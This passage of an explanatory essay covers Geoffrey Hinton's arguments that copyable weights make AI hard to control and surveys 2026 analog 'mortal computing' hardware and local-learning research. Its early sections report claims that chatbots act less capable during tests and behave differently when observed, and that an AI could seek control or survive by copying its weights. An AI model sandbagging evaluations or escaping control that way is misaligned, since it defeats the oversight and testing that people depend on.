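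Copying matters more to Hinton's claim that people couldn't stop such a system. Destroying a computer doesn't destroy the AI if someone, or the AI itself, has saved the weights elsewhere. His other reason is that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. In the Nobel Prize interview, the only good example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to bring about.

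Copying also creates a risk even if the AI has no goals of its own. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and train it further for harmful purposes. Hinton called releasing the weights of large models "crazy".

### Would analog AI be safer?

In 2023 Hinton suggested to the magazine WIRED that analog AI might be safer because its copies could not merge. Each machine would have to learn for itself, and a thief or careless developer could not spread its abilities by publishing its weights.

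Distillation weakens this protection, since one machine's outputs can train many others at once. The knowledge doesn't have to degrade with each imitation either, because a student network can do better than an unreliable teacher if the teacher's mistakes don't follow a pattern that the student learns too. Hinton described to Sana an experiment in which a network trained on handwritten digits got its error down to 5% or less, even though half the labels were wrong. Analog hardware would therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities but not prevent it.

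Mortal computing would also make some safety tests harder. Hinton noted in the Nobel interview that developers can freeze a model's weights and measure its bias, which they can't do with people, who behave differently when they know they are being measured. One set of tests can cover all identical digital copies, whereas each analog machine would need its own. By 2026 Hinton believed that AI systems also change their behaviour under observation. He said in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that chatbots act less capable than they are during tests and sometimes ask whether someone is testing them, so freezing the weights is still useful but can't guarantee honest results.

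In his May 2023 talk, Hinton said competition between companies and between countries made it unrealistic to expect anyone to stop developing AI. The same competition would also discourage a company from voluntarily switching to analog hardware that learns less well than its rivals' hardware.

### Hinton's statements of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Hinton often put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, though he told Bartlett that the figure was "just gut". That year he also changed his emphasis from controlling AI to making it care about people. At the conference covered by Fox Business, he called for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", with a built-in drive to protect human life. This proposal addresses the premise about goals but not the ability to copy weights.

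In 2026 Hinton told Big Technology that AI models are already conscious, citing their awareness of being tested. Critics reply that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything. Hinton's argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on it being conscious, because a system without experiences could still pursue control as a subgoal.

The dispute over Hinton's record began in September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of AI doom "hurtful". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes Huang on Hinton: "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Huang added that the 10–20% figure was "not grounded on science", but he also said that AI companies should not release systems they do not control.

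Hinton answered in an interview that the Guardian published on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and compared it to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. He added that people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents communicating with each other as fantasy a few years earlier, but it had since come true. On the same day, he, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other scientists published an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. In November, Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton had also warned of "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

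Huang is right that no calculation supports the 10–20% figure, as Hinton had already acknowledged. The bus comparison shows why a 10% risk would matter, but it isn't evidence that the risk is that high. Some of Hinton's predictions have also failed. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, yet hospitals still need them. But Huang is wrong that every prediction failed, and his own company, Nvidia, benefited from one that came true. Hinton told Sana that in 2009 he advised a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's graphics processors because they were the future.

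## Has analog AI hardware become "mortal"?

Analog AI hardware has mostly not become mortal. Commercial analog chips in late 2026 are mainly meant to run models trained on digital computers, and much of the research on analog chips aims to make the same weights work on every chip. Some laboratory devices learn in place, but only on small tasks and usually with digital help. In one memristor experiment, researchers even rewrote the learned weights with little loss of accuracy.

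Three questions show whether a system is mortal in Hinton's sense:

- Where did training take place?
- Would the same weights work on a second chip?
- Can the chip learn in place?

A mortal computer learns on its own circuit, and what it learns works poorly on any other.

### How a memory array multiplies

Memristor grids are one form of analog in-memory computing. A grid multiplies a vector (the input voltages on its rows) by a matrix (the conductances that store the weights), and the currents in its columns are the result. Jon Peddie Research's *Weebit Nano opens ReRAM silicon to researchers exploring in-memory AI* (2026) explains that the multiplication follows from Ohm's law and the addition from Kirchhoff's law.

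With two inputs and two outputs, voltages in volts and conductances in microsiemens give currents in microamps:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 30 \\ 20 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column carries 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 microamps, and the second carries 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5 microamps. An array with a thousand rows and a thousand columns would do a million multiplications in one step.

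### Noise, drift and the cost of conversion

*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) describes three points at which errors enter. First, a digital-to-analog converter turns the inputs into voltages with limited resolution. Second, the cells' conductances miss their targets during programming, fluctuate between readings and drift over time. Third, an analog-to-digital converter rounds each column's current to one of a limited number of levels and cuts off anything outside its range.

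Suppose the 30-microsiemens cell in the example drifts down to 28.5. The second column then carries 6.2 microamps instead of 6.5. A 4-bit converter that covers 0 to 7.5 microamps has 16 levels, 0.5 apart, so it rounds the current to 6.0. The 5% drift in one cell therefore causes an error of almost 8% in the output.

A mortal computer could adapt to some of these errors but not all. A programming error stays the same from one use to the next, so training on the device can compensate for it. Read noise changes every time, so training can only make the network less sensitive to it. Drift slowly changes the circuit that the weights were trained for. Ulmann and colleagues note that a chip may therefore need periodic retraining or recalibration. The same would apply to a chip that had learned in place.

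More precise converters would help, but the power and area of analog circuits grow exponentially with their precision (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025, *Analog Foundation Models*). Conversion can already use more energy than the analog calculation, according to Ulmann and colleagues. Designers could avoid most conversions by passing analog signals straight from layer to layer, but the errors would then have to stay small across many layers.

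### The commercial chips

Developers usually train a network in software on powerful servers and then transfer the weights to an analog chip, as *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) describes. This makes commercial sense because saving power when running the network matters more than learning on the chip. Ulmann and colleagues estimate that running a trained network accounts for more than 90% of total energy and cost when many people use it.

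EnCharge, a company that grew out of research at Princeton, announced its EN100 chip in May 2025. It says the chip performs more than 200 trillion operations per second at about 8.25 watts. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company had published no price, shipment figures or benchmarks by November 2026. The chip calculates with charge on capacitors, which are more uniform than memristors because their capacitance depends mainly on their geometry.

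The EN100 also has 32 gigabytes of conventional memory. If a model's weights are stored there and streamed into the analog circuits, anyone can copy them like any other file. Streaming the weights also limits the chip's speed. Peddie calculates that one chip could generate at most about 10 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight. EnCharge's larger card has four chips and 128 gigabytes of memory, and uses about 40 watts. GPT-3's 175 billion weights would fit on it at 4 bits each, but by the same arithmetic it could generate only about three tokens a second.

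TetraMem's MLX300 instead keeps the weights inside the cells that do the calculation. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has sent the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The chip's efficiency of 50–80 trillion operations per second per watt is still a target. It holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights, about 2,700 times fewer than GPT-3 has. Research designs are denser. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a flash-memory circuit with 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. Even at that density, GPT-3's weights would take up about 36,000 square millimetres, roughly half of a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

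Mythic also uses flash cells. Its chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that matrix multiplication makes up 95% of the problem. Mythic has partnered with Videantis, a maker of digital processors, to handle the other 5%. The interview discusses a potential hundredfold efficiency gain over graphics processors, not a measured one.

Anatrix's AX100 instead solves matrix equations. In the two-by-two example, it would start from the currents, 4 and 6.5, and find the voltages, 0.2 and 0.1. Circuits of this kind feed their outputs back to their inputs until they settle on the solution. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports that the AX100 solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds. In the company's own experiments with two AI models, the method cut the computation needed to update their parameters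 by 92% and 56%. The chip might therefore speed up training, but its circuit represents the equation to be solved, so the trained model can remain on a digital computer.

### Preparing language models for imperfect chips

Büchel and colleagues at IBM wanted one set of weights that would work on many chips, even though each chip has different errors. They retrained two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, while adding fresh random noise to the weights on every forward pass. Noise of about 2–3% of the largest weight in each output channel worked best. Because the noise kept changing, the models couldn't adapt to one pattern of errors and had to learn weights that tolerated many.

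The training used distillation, with the original model as the teacher. That model also generated the training text, and 20 billion tokens were enough, which is less than 1% of the original training data. In tests with noise modelled on real hardware, the retrained models did about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. Büchel and colleagues used distillation to make analog weights copyable, whereas Hinton needed it because mortal weights can't be copied.

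Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining altogether. The largest weight in an array sets the scale for all the others, so a few very large weights make every conductance error matter more. They spread large weights out with a rotation $R$ and undo the rotation digitally afterwards:

$$Wx = R^\top (RW)x$$

For example, one input might feed two outputs with weights 8 and 0. A suitable rotation makes both stored weights 5.66. If conductance errors are 2% of the largest weight, the typical error falls from 0.16 to 0.11, and undoing the rotation doesn't increase the error. The full method also subtracts the average input before the analog step and adds its effect back digitally.

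In a simulation of resistive memory one day after programming, Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, averaged 27.0% accuracy without preparation and 72.2% with it, compared with 74.4% on exact digital hardware. Earlier studies of language models on analog hardware had used models with 1–3 billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026).

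Results on physical chips have been worse. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran matrix multiplications from several language models on a cluster of 16 analog flash chips and did the remaining calculations digitally. Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while LLaDA-8B's fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%.

The difference probably comes from how the two models generate text. Llama produces one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones, so an error caused by the hardware affects everything that follows. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and first fills in the positions it predicts with the most confidence. Doubling its number of steps to 512 reduced the drop to about 3 points, but also doubled the time and energy. The two models were trained differently, which could explain part of the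 gap. However, in a matched pair with 125 million parameters each, analog hardware also raised the diffusion model's loss by less (0.19%) than the conventional model's (0.75%).

Ulmann and colleagues conclude that nobody can simply train a network once and copy its weights between analog chips. They call this mortal computation and say each system needs at least its own fine-tuning. Llama's result shows why, but the IBM and Phi-4 simulations suggest that good preparation can remove most of the loss. Even a chip that needs fine-tuning is less mortal than Hinton's machines if its owner keeps the original weights in a digital file. If the chip breaks, the owner loses the adjustments made for it but keeps most of what training produced.

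Fine-tuning can also train only a small part of the model. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) keeps the pretrained weights fixed on the analog arrays and trains a small set of added weights, which adapt the model to both its task and the hardware's flaws.

### Devices that learn in place

In an early physical test of the Forward-Forward algorithm, Oguz, Ke and colleagues sent laser pulses through five metres of optical fibre, which mixed the signals in a complicated way between the network's trainable layers (*Forward-Forward Training of an Optical Neural Network*, 2023). The network had 24,638 parameters and trained on 4,000 MNIST digits. It reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for a similar all-digital network trained with Forward-Forward and 91.8% for one trained with backpropagation.

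The experiment supports Hinton's claim that the algorithm can train around a component nobody has modelled. But the fibre itself didn't learn, because all the trained weights were digital. Anyone could copy them, although they might work less well with another fibre that mixed the light differently. *Programmable Optical Spectrum Shapers as Computing Primitives for Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), a later optical paper, recommends the algorithm as the more practical option for training in place.

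Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) came closer to a mortal computer in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* by training the memristors themselves. A pretrained digital network turned each photograph into 32 numbers, and a two-layer memristor network used those numbers to tell four species of bear apart. The memristor network used up to 8,064 memristors, two for each weight.

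Each weight was the difference between the conductances of its two memristors. A pulse of less than 1 volt slightly lowered a memristor's conductance, so a pulse to the positive memristor reduced the weight and a pulse to the negative one raised it. The pulses were imprecise, and the team didn't check their effect. This method used 460 times less energy per update than the usual one of programming, checking and correcting.

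Forward-Forward averaged 89.5% over five runs and backpropagation on the same devices averaged 90.0%, but the difference was within the experimental uncertainty. Both reached about 93.8% in ordinary software. The memristors physically stored and changed the weights, but software calculated the layers' weighted sums from the measured conductances. A one-layer network that did its sums on the chip averaged only 69.5%, using gradients computed in software. The single layer was more sensitive to imprecise updates. The analog sums were not the main problem, because control runs with software sums gave similar results.

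The team also tested rewriting learned weights into memristors. They took a network trained with a related one-pass method, rounded its weights to six levels and programmed them in the usual way. Accuracy was 90.07%, compared with 90.62% before rounding. But after 25 hours of constant reading, the rewritten network had lost nearly 3 percentage points, while the network trained directly with gentle pulses had stayed within about half a point of its starting accuracy. The knowledge could therefore be copied, but the copy was less durable. The programming method probably caused this, so a gentler one might make copies last longer.

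Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) extended local learning to convolutional layers in a follow-up, *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*. They replaced the sum of squares with a measure that rewards differences between neighbouring positions in an image, so a layer can't score well just by responding strongly everywhere. They tested the method in simulations that replayed the measured behaviour of 2,457 devices. On photographs of house numbers, local learning reached 84.9% accuracy with highly variable memristors, while backpropagation reached 31.5%. On phase-change memory, which is more predictable, the two methods were almost equal, but local learning needed 59 times fewer pulses.

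This is the best evidence here for Hinton's view that unreliable hardware favours local learning, but it comes from a simulation, and backpropagation had to use the same crude pulses. More careful programming would probably help backpropagation, but it would use more energy and cause more wear.

Other learning methods can work on hardware whose exact properties are unknown. *Remotely programming the weights of a spintronic neural network* (2026) describes a network of magnetic devices that learned by trial and error, undoing changes that didn't help. It reached 90% accuracy at telling 0 from 1 and 95–100% at three drone-recognition tasks, matching an equivalent software network. However, trial and error becomes slow as networks grow.

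Equilibrium propagation may scale better. As Ulmann and colleagues explain, the circuit first settles with its outputs free, then settles again while a weak force pushes the outputs towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its device in the two states. Both phases use the same physical circuit, so it can still find a reliable gradient despite its flaws.

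*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Jaiswal, Datta and Makin, 2025) proposes another way to save energy. Each unit sends only 0 or 1, chosen at random with a probability that depends on its input, so the circuit can add weights without multiplying. If three inputs are 1, 0 and 1 and their weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, the circuit just adds 0.3 and 0.5. Magnetic components could produce the random bits using little energy.

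The team ran all the experiments in software and estimated energy savings of 10 to 100 times from counts of multiplications and memory accesses, but didn't measure them. A version with seven random bits per unit reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST and 72.4% on CIFAR-10, using a later variant of Forward-Forward that needs no negative data.

The table applies the three questions to the main systems.

| System | Where training takes place | Same weights on a second device? | Learns in place? |
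|---|---|---|---|
| EnCharge EN100 | Digital computers | Yes, if the weights stay in its digital memory | Not a stated use |
| TetraMem MLX300 and Mythic's chips | Digital computers, in the usual workflow | Yes, but each chip adds its own errors | Not a stated use |
| Anatrix AX100 | Does not store a trained network | Does not apply | No, but may speed up training |
| Flash cluster used by Feng and colleagues | Digital computers | Yes, with a loss that depends on the model | No |
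| Optical fibre used by Oguz and colleagues | Digital layers, with the fibre in the loop | Perhaps, after retraining for the new fibre | Only the digital layers |
| Memristors used by Renaudineau and colleagues | On the memristors, with software help | Probably, since rewriting cost about half a point | Yes |

### The digital route to a cheap language model

Digital models of a given ability have meanwhile become much smaller. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, while GPT-3 has 46 times as many. Microsoft reported in 2024 that Phi-3-mini scored about 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. GPT-3 had scored about 44% in 2020.

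At 4 bits per weight, Phi-3-mini takes up 1.9 gigabytes. A Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer, can read about 17 gigabytes a second from memory, so it can generate at most about nine tokens a second. The 8-gigabyte version launched at $80 in 2023, and its price has since risen. It uses roughly 10 watts under heavy load. By this rough estimate, a digital device can already exceed GPT-3's ability, but it costs far more than the dollar Hinton imagined for his toaster and uses somewhat more power.

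By the same calculation, an EN100 could produce up to 36 tokens a second at about 8 watts. Most of that advantage would come from its faster memory, because reading the weights limits speed in both cases. Analog hardware could save much more energy when the weights never leave the array. For models that fit, Karfakis and Gupta cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 graphics processor. Fitting them is still difficult, since Phi-3-mini would fill about 60 of TetraMem's chips.
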